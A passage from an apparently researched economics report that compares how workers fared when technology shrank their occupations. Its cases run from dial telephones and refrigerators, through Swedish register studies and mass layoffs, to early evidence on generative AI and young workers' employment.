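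Marriage makes "no longer working" hard to interpret. In the sample of operators and neighbours, about 71 per cent of the unmarried women married within ten years, and 41 per cent of the whole sample were working at the end. Comparing operators with similar neighbours removes the departures that would have happened anyway, but it cannot show whether a former operator who kept house in 1930 had wanted to keep her job. Some employers refused to hire married women or dismissed women who married. AT&T also preferred single women but rarely enforced this, and by 1940 about 40 per cent of telephone industry operators were married. A married operator who lost her job may have found that other employers would not hire her.

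Newspapers made light of the problem. In 1925 the Indianapolis Star reported, under a headline about Cupid beating hunger, that 25 of the 250 women affected by a conversion were about to marry. Feigenbaum and Gross find no rise in marriage among younger operators after conversions. Among unmarried women over 25, the estimated increase was between 3 and 6 percentage points, depending on the comparison, and only the higher estimate is close to statistically significant.

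### The women who never became operators

To study entrants, Feigenbaum and Gross took all white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 in each census from 1910 to 1940 and compared the work and other activities of those in a city before and after its conversion. They used cities that had not converted to estimate what would have happened anyway. This method did not require following individual women over time. The women aged 16 to 25 in 1940 were mostly children when the dial arrived.

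Conversion did not detectably reduce the share of these women who had jobs, or change the shares who were married or in school. The best estimate is that employment rose by 0.03 percentage points, while the number of operators fell by an amount equal to 0.66 per cent of all young women. But the true change in employment could be anything from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9, so the employment figures alone cannot firmly rule out that every lost operator job left one more woman without work.

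Stronger evidence that other jobs replaced the lost ones comes from the occupations that grew. These are the changes in the share of young working women in each:

| Occupation | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 points | −1.16 points |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
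| Office machine operators | +0.03 | +0.06 |

The gains almost exactly equal the losses, and they were concentrated in a few jobs. If the women had spread across existing occupations in proportion to size, restaurants would have gained only about 0.06 points instead of 0.8.

Typists earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less, and more than half of the women who would have been operators worked in restaurants instead. For women aged 21 to 25, the typical pay of their occupations did not change. For those aged 16 to 20, it fell by an average of 1.9 per cent, which probably overstates the drop. Fewer than 2 in 100 of them had changed occupation, so even if each had lost half her pay, the average would have fallen by only about 1 per cent. The claim that later cohorts often found jobs of similar quality therefore holds better for women aged 21 to 25 than for those aged 16 to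 20.

The same conversions harmed working operators but left later cohorts' employment intact. A 16-year-old in 1935 could learn to type instead, while a 35-year-old operator had seniority and experience that no restaurant or office would pay for. In English bootmaking, by contrast, the change was slow enough for older men to finish their careers while the young avoided the trade. Operators did not have that much time, although the public usually knew about a conversion in advance.

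### Why other jobs appeared

Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations, the simplest being that young women accepted lower wages until employers hired them all. The 1940 census, the first to record wages, shows no sign of lower pay in converted cities, but the data are too thin to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction. The new typists and waitresses do not appear to have pushed others out either, since young white women's share of these jobs stayed the same in the census.

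The dial created little work for young women directly. Most of the technicians who maintained the exchanges were men, and young women's employment elsewhere in the telephone industry did not grow. Cheaper calls cannot explain the new jobs either, since telephone companies usually raised their rates when they converted. The time saved was also small. In the working paper that preceded the article, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) put it at less than an hour and a half a year for the average business telephone, based on AT&T's estimate of 2.4 seconds a call and about 2,150 calls a year. Conversions also did not coincide with growth in the number of electricians, car mechanics or truck drivers, which would have suggested that another new technology was arriving at the same time.

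Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for the women telephone companies no longer hired. Most of the growth in typing and secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed such workers by 1900. An example would be a doctor hiring a stenographer to take patients' notes. The working paper also found about 20 per cent more newspaper help-wanted advertisements for typists and waitresses after conversions, but no increase for stenographers or secretaries.

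This explanation rests partly on ruling out the others, and the evidence for it is uneven. Restaurant work, which provided more of the jobs, did not spread into new industries as office work did. A typist in a doctor's surgery was doing familiar work for a new kind of employer, so her job is a clear example of other work absorbing these women but only weak evidence that new tasks did. Office work was also expanding across the country in these years, so women who would otherwise have become operators were looking for jobs at a good time.

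The recovery was weaker where fewer employers wanted young women. Conversions were more likely to reduce young women's employment in cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, and in cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. The fall was larger where the slump was worse. Feigenbaum writes in Broadstreet that young women whose cities converted during the Depression fared much worse than those whose cities converted before or after it. The absorption of later cohorts therefore depended partly on timing.

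### Icemen and their sons

These estimates do not cover the operators' children. Haustein (2025), in *Melting Opportunities*, studied the children of icemen, who delivered blocks of ice for iceboxes in American homes until electric refrigerators made their work obsolete. The inflation-adjusted price of an electric refrigerator fell from about $600 in 1925 to $275 in 1935, and the share of households that owned one rose from 9 per cent in 1930 to about 46 per cent in 1940.

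Refrigerators did not reach a county on a single date, so Haustein measures exposure by the share of a county's households that owned one in 1940. Using linked censuses from 1900 to 1940, Haustein compares fathers who sold or delivered ice with fathers in other wholesale and retail trades, and checks whether the gap between them widened more after 1930 in counties where refrigerators were common. The 1930 sample has 3,890 fathers in the ice trade, 29 per cent of them self-employed.

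A rise of 37 percentage points in refrigerator ownership made an iceman about 11 points more likely to have left the trade ten years later, on top of the 70 per cent who would have left anyway. It also moved him into an occupation that paid about 12 per cent less. Fathers aged 40 or under changed trades and lost pay, while older fathers were about 5 points more likely to leave the labour force. Telephone operators divided by age in a similar way, although their oldest group began at 26. Employees mostly left the ice trade, while many of the self-employed gave up their businesses and took jobs in it. The share of the self-employed in managerial occupations fell from 74 per cent to 34 per cent.

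The effect on their sons depended on the boys' ages. Boys who were 6 to 9 in 1930 were about 20 percentage points less likely to be in school ten years later, when about 36 percent would otherwise have been enrolled. More of them were working or looking for work, though that result is less certain. The drop in schooling is clear only for sons of self-employed fathers. It is just as large when the father had given up his business, so the boys had not simply left school to help run it. Haustein thinks their families needed the money.

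A drop of 20 points is very large compared with a 12 per cent fall in the fathers' pay, and much larger than the 3-point effect on shoemakers' sons. The drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points to more than 30, so its direction is more certain than its size. Self-employed fathers may also have lost savings and equipment, which an estimate based on occupations would miss.

Haustein finds no effect on boys who were 10 to 17 in 1930. Ten years later they were as likely as other traders' sons to have jobs and to work for themselves, and their occupations paid as much. Only about 30 per cent of households had a refrigerator in 1935, so many of these older boys would have finished school before refrigerators became common. The study doesn't compare their schooling, however, so some may still have left school early. It also cannot show what the younger boys eventually lost, because they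 were only 16 to 19 in 1940, the last census it uses.

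## Workers in shrinking occupations since the 1980s: evidence from lifetime earnings registers

Modern tax and social insurance registers cover the years between ten-yearly censuses. Employers report each worker's pay every year under an identity number that stays the same from job to job. Researchers with access to these registers can add up a person's earnings over a whole career, including years with no earnings, without matching names across records.

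Sweden's registers have a yearly entry from 1985 to 2013 for everyone aged 16 to 64 living in the country, so researchers lose track of few people. By comparison, Cockriel could follow 23 per cent of the American shoemakers of 1860. The Swedish registers show yearly earnings but not hours, so a fall in earnings may mean lower pay, a shorter week or months without work.

### Swedish careers and American job counts

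*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues 2022, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2023) examines how much Swedish workers lost when their occupations shrank. It follows 877,324 people who were 25 to 36 in 1985, old enough to have settled on an occupation and too young to reach the usual retirement age before 2013.

The study identified shrinking occupations from American data, using a US Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook that describes hundreds of occupations and gives the number of people in each. It counted an occupation as declining if its American employment fell by more than 25 per cent between 1984 and 2016, since smaller falls could be errors in matching old job titles to new ones. Swedish figures would have been less useful because after 1990 they sort workers into only 172 occupations, which hides the disappearance of small ones. A fall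 in Swedish employment could also result partly from workers' own decisions to leave, which the study was trying to explain.

In 1985 about 13 per cent of Swedish employees worked in occupations that later declined, among them typists, office telephone operators, machine fitters and clothing seamstresses. Over the next 28 years, employment in these occupations fell by about a third compared with other occupations that had similar workers. Retirement alone could have shrunk them by about twice that much, so many employers could have managed the decline by hiring fewer people.

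The main comparison is between workers in declining occupations and other workers of the same gender, age, education, county and 1985 earnings. Those in declining occupations might still have been less able, so Edin and colleagues checked men's test scores from military enlistment. Men in declining occupations had scored about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation lower on reasoning and on traits such as coping with stress. Among men with the same education, earnings and other characteristics, those gaps mostly disappeared, as did differences in their parents' schooling and pay. The declining occupations therefore did not simply hold weaker workers who would have fallen behind anyway.

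### A small average loss and a larger one for the low-paid

Workers in declining occupations earned 347,000 kronor less between 1986 and 2013 than similar workers in other occupations, in 2014 prices. The loss was 5 per cent of average total earnings of 6.9 million. They also spent about six months less in work. When Edin and colleagues compared them only with people in similar occupations and industries, the losses fell to 126,000 kronor, or just under 2 per cent, and two months of work.

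The narrower comparison is less likely to be distorted by hidden differences between workers, but it also compares occupations with more similar employment trends, so the relative fall in employment is about a fifth instead of a third. In both comparisons, a 10 per cent fall in an occupation's relative employment reduced its workers' career earnings by roughly 1 per cent.

The average hides large differences within each occupation. The table groups workers by their 1985 pay rank within their occupation, and the ranges come from the two comparisons.

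| Pay rank within the occupation | Earnings lost, in years of starting pay | Employment lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 3.0 to 4.0 | 1.2 to 1.4 years |
| Middle third | 1.0 to 1.9 | 0 to 0.3 years |
| Highest third | Between a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 0.6 | None |

For the lowest-paid third, the loss was 8 to 11 per cent of career earnings. A simple economic model predicts instead that the best workers lose most, because the worst typists can become equally poor cashiers for similar pay, while the best typists won't all turn out to be the best cashiers. Edin and colleagues explain the result by the difficulty of changing occupations, since people who would earn little in a new occupation also take longer to find a job in it. The lowest-paid third did spend about 63 more days unemployed, a fifth more than the average.

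These declines had various causes, including trade, so the study also looked for those that technology explained. About 8 per cent of employees were in occupations whose decline was clearly linked to a new technology, and their losses were similar to those in other declining occupations. In some occupations, a known technology had taken over all or nearly all of the tasks, which makes them more like the weavers and telephone operators of earlier episodes. Workers in these occupations lost 5 to 7 per cent.

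### Switching, unemployment and early retirement

Most people changed occupation whether or not theirs was shrinking. In 2013, 29 per cent of the sample were still in their 1985 occupation, and the share was 11 percentage points lower for those whose occupation declined. People who stayed in a declining occupation did not do significantly worse than those who left it. The people who left probably helped those who stayed by keeping the occupation from becoming overcrowded, whereas handloom weavers had few opportunities to move to other work.

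Unemployment accounts for about a third of the working time that people in declining occupations lost, and state retraining for just under a tenth. For the lowest-paid third, the two together account for only 22 per cent of the lost time. The registers don't show whether workers spent the rest of the time on private courses, looking for work without benefits or out of the labour force. Yearly losses were greatest in the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s.

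Workers who were 37 to 48 in 1985 lost somewhat more working time, up to eight months, about half of it because they retired slightly earlier. Those who were 49 to 60 lost less, because most had retired before their occupations shrank much.

### Why the average may be an upper bound

Edin and colleagues argue that the true average loss is probably no more than 2 to 5 per cent. The gap they measured between two groups may overstate the loss, because the technology that harmed one group may have helped the other. Suppose typists and similar workers in other occupations would each have earned 100 without computers, but with computers the typists earn 98 and the others earn 103. The gap is 5, but the typists have lost only 2. In Sweden the typical worker's real wage grew by about 1.8 per cent a year over the period, and average pay rose for every combination of age, gender and education.

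The argument fails if former typists crowded into the comparison group's jobs. To check, Edin and colleagues left out groups of related occupations in which only some had declined, since displaced workers would most likely have moved within those groups. The estimated loss rose slightly, to between 3 and 6 per cent. Some crowding may have occurred, and the average loss may have exceeded 5 per cent, though it would still be modest.

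### From a percentage to years of pay

Cockriel's model puts the American shoemakers' loss at up to 2.2 years of wages. The Swedish loss can be expressed in the same unit. Because pay rose, the average Swedish worker earned 38.7 times their starting annual pay over the 28 years. When Edin and colleagues measured each person's earnings against starting pay, the broad comparison gave a loss of 5.4 per cent and the narrow one 2.9 per cent:

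- 5.4 per cent × 38.7 = about 2.1 years of starting pay
- 2.9 per cent × 38.7 = about 1.1 years of starting pay

The higher Swedish figure is close to Cockriel's for shoemakers, but the two measure different things. The Swedish figure is the loss in recorded earnings, averaged over all declining occupations. Cockriel's is a modelled loss that also includes the lost chance to pass on the trade, and it applies only to the most exposed counties.

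The loss in years of pay also depends on which year's pay is used. A 5 per cent loss over 28 years equals about two years of 1985 pay, but only 1.4 years of average pay over the whole period. A Swede who lost two years of 1985 pay still earned about 36 times that pay in total by 2013, so the loss was much easier to bear than it would have been for a shoemaker on $304 a year.

### What a mass layoff costs

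People who lose their jobs when an employer closes or shrinks sharply fare much worse than the average worker in a shrinking occupation. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) uses Pennsylvania records from 1974 to 1986 to compare two groups: people who lost their jobs after at least six years at a firm that then cut its workforce by 30 per cent or more, and people who kept their jobs.

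Workers who lost their jobs in late 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in the late 1970s. In 1986 they earned about $2,100 less. Over the same years, the annual earnings of people who kept their jobs rose by about $3,100, and those of the displaced workers would presumably have risen as much. Their loss was therefore about $5,200 a year, or 24 per cent of their earlier earnings. Comparing only their earlier and later earnings would miss more than half of this loss.

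Five years after losing their jobs, workers displaced between 1980 and 1986 still earned on average about 25 per cent less than expected, with little sign of recovery. Time out of work explained at most a quarter of the total loss, and the rest came from lower earnings in new jobs. Former manufacturing workers who found a job in the same narrow industry lost 17 per cent, while those who left manufacturing lost 38 per cent. This fits Barnett's view that workers lose most when they can't use their old skill, but even those who stayed in their industry had large losses. If the losses lasted until retirement, they came to about $80,000 in present value, more than three years of earlier pay.

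About a quarter of the workers had no further earnings in the Pennsylvania registers, because they had stayed out of work, moved to another state or become self-employed. Jacobson and colleagues left these workers out. Counting them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) uses American Social Security data from 1974 to 2008, which cover workers even if they move between states. It looks at men aged 50 or younger who had been in their jobs for at least three years. Men displaced in an expansion lost 25 per cent of their earlier pay in the first year and were still about 10 per cent down ten to twenty years later. Those displaced in a recession lost 39 per cent at first and 15 to 20 per cent in the long run.

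Davis and von Wachter added up twenty years of lost earnings, discounted at 5 per cent a year. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their earlier pay if they were displaced when national unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. Men displaced in an average year lost 12 per cent of their future earnings.

Mass-layoff studies and the Swedish study can both be right because they average over different people. The Swedish figure covers everyone who worked in a declining occupation in 1985, including those who left for better jobs and those who were never at risk. If a quarter of them had lost 20 per cent of their career earnings and the others nothing, the average loss would be 5 per cent. Mass-layoff studies cover only people who lost a job, so they are a better guide to the effects of displacement, while the Swedish study better shows what a worker in a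 declining occupation could expect before knowing who would be dismissed.

Layoffs also do more damage because they are sudden and often hit a whole district at once. In Pennsylvania, workers displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, when the local economy was depressed, lost 34 per cent of their earnings in the fifth year, compared with 19 per cent for those displaced in Philadelphia in 1985. But neither of these American studies isolates the effect of machines. Many of the Pennsylvania workers came from steel and other metal firms, where wages were unusually high, so they had more to lose.

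### The children of displaced fathers

Registers that link parents to children can extend the comparison to the next generation. Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens (2008), in *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement*, followed more than 39,000 Canadian fathers and sons from 1978 to 1999. Sons whose fathers had lost their jobs when a firm closed earned about 9 per cent less than similar men whose fathers had not. They were also more likely to receive unemployment insurance and social assistance. The effect came mainly from families with the lowest incomes.

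The Canadian sons' loss is close to that of shoemakers' sons, whose occupations paid up to 7.6 per cent less in the most exposed counties, but the Canadian figure is more reliable because it comes from the sons' own earnings. It also better isolates the effect of the father's lost income. A firm's closure rarely eliminates the trade his son would have entered, whereas the stitching machine took away both the father's income and the son's likely occupation.

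American evidence is less settled. Page, Stevens and Lindo, in *Parental Income Shocks and Outcomes of Disadvantaged Youth in the United States*, found that the result depended on how they defined displacement. With the definitions least likely to include job losses caused by the parents' own conduct, they found signs of lasting harm to children in low-income families, especially young children. Haustein found a similar pattern among icemen's sons, where the youngest boys lost schooling.

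A father's income may also matter less for his children in some countries. In *Job losses and child outcomes*, Bratberg, Nilsen and Vaage (2007) found that Norwegian children's earnings depended fairly little on their parents' earnings, as earlier Scandinavian studies had. A Canadian estimate may therefore not apply well to the Swedish workers' children.

### Recent American estimates for technology

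*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) measures technology more directly than Edin and colleagues could. It compares the text of important patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, then follows American workers' earnings from 1978 to 2016. Workers' earnings fell when labour-saving inventions appeared for their routine tasks. More than half of the average loss came from people who changed employers and took a large pay cut at the same time, so the losses fell heavily on a minority.

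They also found that other workers in the same industry earned more when new technology arrived, which supports the Swedish argument for an upper bound. Technology that helped people do their work raised new entrants' earnings but lowered those of older and better-paid workers, probably because it made some of their experience obsolete.

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs looked only at people who had lost a job. They used surveys of more than 20,000 Americans to identify those who had lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other job losers. They took about a month longer to find work. Those who lost their jobs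 between 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

The studies disagree about who loses most. In Sweden, it was the lowest-paid workers in each occupation. Kogan and colleagues found that labour-saving inventions reduced earnings about equally across ages and pay levels, while Goldman's economists estimated that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others. The findings on age are compatible if young workers lose jobs more often but recover better. Davis and von Wachter found that younger men were more likely to lose their jobs in mass layoffs. The disagreement about low-paid workers is harder to explain, and may come from differences between the two countries or between the two measures of technology.

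Moving to another occupation may also help less than the Swedish results imply. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that workers in occupations hit by automation recover only about 20 per cent of their wage loss by switching. Automation tends to affect similar occupations together, so the jobs that are easiest to move into are often affected as well.

### How much was due to Sweden

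*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same method to compare job loss in seven European countries. Displaced workers' earnings fell least in Sweden and Denmark. They fell three times as much in Italy, Spain and Portugal, mainly because displaced workers there were less likely to find new jobs.

Three features of Sweden could explain the small losses. Unions were strong and generally accepted new technology, on the understanding that the state would help displaced workers find other jobs. The government spent heavily on that help, including retraining. Edin and colleagues cite some evidence that the occupational retraining courses raised earnings. The economy also grew over most of the period, which created job openings.

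Retraining can't be the main reason the average loss was small, because too few people did it. Edin and colleagues' figures imply that only about one worker in eight ever enrolled in a state course after 1992, and being in a declining occupation added about six days of training for the typical worker. Retraining may still have mattered a good deal to those who took part. Goldman's economists found that Americans who trained within three years of losing a job had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the next decade than those who didn't, though those who trained may also have been more determined.

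Growth and an active labour market policy probably helped more people, by making it easier to find the next job. Swedish workers' losses were larger in recessions, when jobs were scarce, which supports this.

Edin and colleagues repeated the comparison for American workers, who had weaker unions and less public help. Average losses were similarly modest, but the estimates were noisier, so the true loss could be considerably larger. The American result makes it less likely that Swedish institutions alone explain the modest losses. Occupations declined slowly in both countries, which let many workers change jobs or retire before being dismissed.

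## How AI compares in speed, in breadth and in whose jobs go first

Unlike the occupations that shrank slowly after the 1980s, today's office jobs face a new technology. Generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request, has been in wide use only since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years of data can't show how careers will turn out, but they do show how far employers have adopted AI, which occupations it reaches and who has lost work first.

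### What AI can do and how much employers use it

AI has improved faster than any loom or bottle machine did. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a software engineering test on which AI scores rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

Employers have moved more slowly. In late 2026, 25.0 per cent of American business establishments used AI and 28.2 per cent expected to use it within six months, according to the Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms the share was above 60 per cent. Figures from before November 2025 are too low to compare, because the bureau then asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). It now asks about any business function. On that wider question, Bonney,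 Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found 18 per cent of firms using AI around the end of 2025, so adoption rose by roughly seven points in a year.

The share of firms using AI understates the share of workers it reaches, because large firms adopt it first. Another survey, which weights firms by number of employees, puts adoption at 78 per cent. TechInformed, a technology news site, explains the gap by firm size, since firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95 per cent of firms but only 26.6 per cent of employment. Weighting can explain only part of the gap, because the Census figure rises only to 32 per cent when weighted the same way. The rest must come from differences in who answered and what they were asked.

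Workers can also start using AI without waiting for their employer, which weavers could not do with power looms. In August 2026, 53 per cent of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In 2023, only 21 per cent had used it at all, according to *How Americans are using AI at work* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026). Frequent users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

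Hours are a better measure of how much work AI does than the share of workers who use it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a national survey in which 45.2 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Workers spent only 6.3 per cent of all working hours using it, and it saved 2.2 per cent. If users work the same hours on average as other workers, a user with a 40-hour week spent about five and a half hours with AI and saved about two.

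| Technology | Period | How far it had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Power loom, Britain | 20 years, 1813–33 | From 2 per cent of what hand weavers could do to about as much as all of them |
| McKay stitcher, United States | 10 years, 1861–71 | About 40 per cent of American-made shoes |
| Dial telephone, United States | 13 years, 1917–30 | About a third of AT&T's telephones, and 60 per cent by 1940 |
| Generative AI, United States | 3½ years, 2022–26 | 6.3 per cent of working hours |

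The stitcher cut the time needed to make a pair of shoes by about a quarter. By sewing 40 per cent of shoes, it saved about 10 per cent of the labour in shoemaking, or one percentage point a year. AI has saved about 0.6 points a year by workers' own estimates, so the stitcher saved labour faster within its trade than AI has on average. But shoemakers were only about 2 per cent of American workers, so the stitcher saved about 0.2 per cent of the country's labour, less than a tenth of what AI already saves.

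### Few layoffs so far

Very few firms say that AI has led them to cut jobs. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 per cent of firms used AI to help workers with their tasks and 2 per cent had reduced employment because of it. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), more than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Their executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. Retirement alone would remove about ten times as many workers, so firms could make a cut of that size without dismissing anyone.

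Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. They estimated, as of June 2026, that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. The second figure is higher partly because a count of announced layoffs leaves out jobs that employers never filled. The count also depends on which cuts companies choose to blame on AI. Employers attributed a record 38,579 announced cuts to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

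Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and finds that firms have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A year with few AI layoffs therefore may not mean much. The historical cases support his finding about downturns. New York's compositors lost work in the depression of the 1890s, and Swedish workers in declining occupations lost most in recessions. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, so a test of whether AI follows this pattern may come soon.

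The slow start fits the earlier finding that existing workers suffer less when a machine takes decades to spread, as in English bootmaking, but it is weaker evidence that AI will take decades. Shoe factories and telephone companies had to install new equipment at each site. AI also needs heavy construction, but each data centre serves many customers, and a firm that already uses AI for letters can try it on its accounts without installing anything. So the sixty years that English bootmakers had are a poor guide to how long today's office workers have.

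### How past inventions were matched to jobs

Earlier machines mostly affected one trade at a time, so other trades could take in displaced workers. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) compares two centuries of American patents with the work people did to measure how far AI might break that pattern.

Liu and colleagues first had a language model list the tasks in every census occupation for each decade from 1850 to 2010, since a clerk in 1850 did different work from a clerk in 1950. They then converted the text of each task and each patent into a string of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A task counts as exposed when its numbers are close to those of patents from the same period. They also sorted the tasks into manual, cognitive and interpersonal.

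In Liu and colleagues' model, if a technology improves on people at most of an occupation's tasks, as the automatic exchange did for telephone operators, employers need fewer of them. If it takes over only a few tasks, workers can spend more time on the others, produce more and may become more worth hiring. Their example is a tool that files an economist's expenses.

The census figures fit the model. Occupations whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over the next decade, according to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary of the study. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those where exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks grew by 6 to 7 points more. Inventors may have worked on tasks that employers were already trying to cut, so Liu and colleagues also predicted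 exposure from breakthroughs in related fields, such as the advances in information storage that led to better computing in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Why the model reverses the pattern for AI

In 1850 about 88 per cent of new patents related to manual tasks and 8 per cent to cognitive ones. By 2010 the shares were about 60 and 36 per cent. Employment fell throughout the period in occupations whose manual tasks were exposed to new technology. Occupations with exposed cognitive tasks tended to gain employment until about 1960 and lose it afterwards, once computers had begun to do office work. Exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear effect on employment.

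Technology moved jobs away from less educated, lower-paid and mostly male occupations for most of the twentieth century. Between 1910 and 2020, employment in the most educated occupations grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster than in the least educated, and technological exposure explains about 35 per cent of that gap. Telephone operators, who were mostly women, were an exception. So were British hand spinners, but their trade was gone before these patent records begin.

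For AI, the model predicts the reverse, with demand shifting towards middle-skilled, lower-paid and mostly male work, and away from technicians and clerks in particular. Middle-skilled occupations gain at most 0.85 points a year on white-collar ones. At that rate, a clerical occupation would be about 8 per cent smaller relative to a manual one after ten years, which is a small change compared with the McKay stitcher's.

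The reversal follows largely from Liu and colleagues' assumption that AI replaces cognitive tasks that take less than five years of job-specific training to learn. They had no data on what AI has done to occupations. The five-year cut-off already looks low, since AI systems matched or beat experienced professionals on nearly half of a set of realistic tasks in a 2025 study cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. If AI takes over expert work too, highly educated workers will lose more than the forecast implies. The model also predicts only how occupations will fare relative to one another, so it can't show whether total employment will fall.

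Most firms that use AI use it for only a few tasks, a pattern that has helped workers in the past. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI in 23 per cent of firms, and 65 per cent of those firms used it for three tasks or fewer. Firms that had built AI into whole business functions, or invested in it for their operations, were more likely to have declining employment. The extra demand for workers that comes from automating only a few of their tasks should shrink as firms hand over more of each job to AI.

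The breadth of AI weakens the most reassuring finding about telephone operators, that later cohorts of young women found other jobs. Many of them became typists and secretaries, and clerical jobs are now among the most exposed to AI. Daily use of AI is also spread across the economy, from 44 per cent of employees in technology and 29 per cent in finance to between 8 and 17 per cent in the seven industries that use it least. Barnett's finding that a worker's loss depends on how much of the old skill is still useful looks stronger, since it concerns tasks and doesn't depend on how many trades a machine affects.

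### Young workers in the American payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for early effects of AI in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in all, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up or do, divided them into five groups, and compared employment by age.

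Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The same shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

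The number of young workers fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Dismissals and resignations fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed occupations as among those in the least exposed. Base pay barely changed, although the data omit bonuses and shares. Employment fell more where people use AI to do a task outright than where they use it for help, judging by records of conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude.

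The 19 per cent figure probably overstates how many young people ended up without a job. Someone who can't get a job as a junior programmer may take a shop job, which raises employment in the comparison group and widens the gap. Total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in these firms fell by only about 2 per cent. But employment in every older age group grew, so less exposed jobs did not take in all the young people whom firms no longer hired for exposed ones.

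### Whether interest rates or over-hiring explain the gap

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Either could have hurt young office workers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these and other explanations by comparing only occupations that were alike in some respect other than their exposure to AI. The table shows how much less employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed.

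| Occupations compared are alike in | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not clearly different from zero |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The occupations they affect most, such as construction, have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

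Over-hiring explains part of the relative decline in the occupations most exposed to AI, but mostly the part before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These occupations gained 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic boom, lost those 13 points by November 2022, and have lost another 17 since. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly.

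Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because controlling for it halves the gap. Recent graduates may have learned less during the pandemic, or firms may want fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Exposed jobs that need no degree, such as bank teller and receptionist, also lost ground, which supports that reply. AI probably explains some of the gap and perhaps most of it, but nobody has isolated its share.

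It is also unclear how far the result applies outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true gap there could be zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial firms, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration.

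Other studies from 2026 find less harm, or find it concentrated among young workers in exposed occupations. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, by Fairlie and Wu, found that recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. This is compatible with the payroll study if graduates took jobs outside the exposed occupations. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France fell most in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that used AI heavily was similar to that at other firms.

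### Why Danish earnings have not moved

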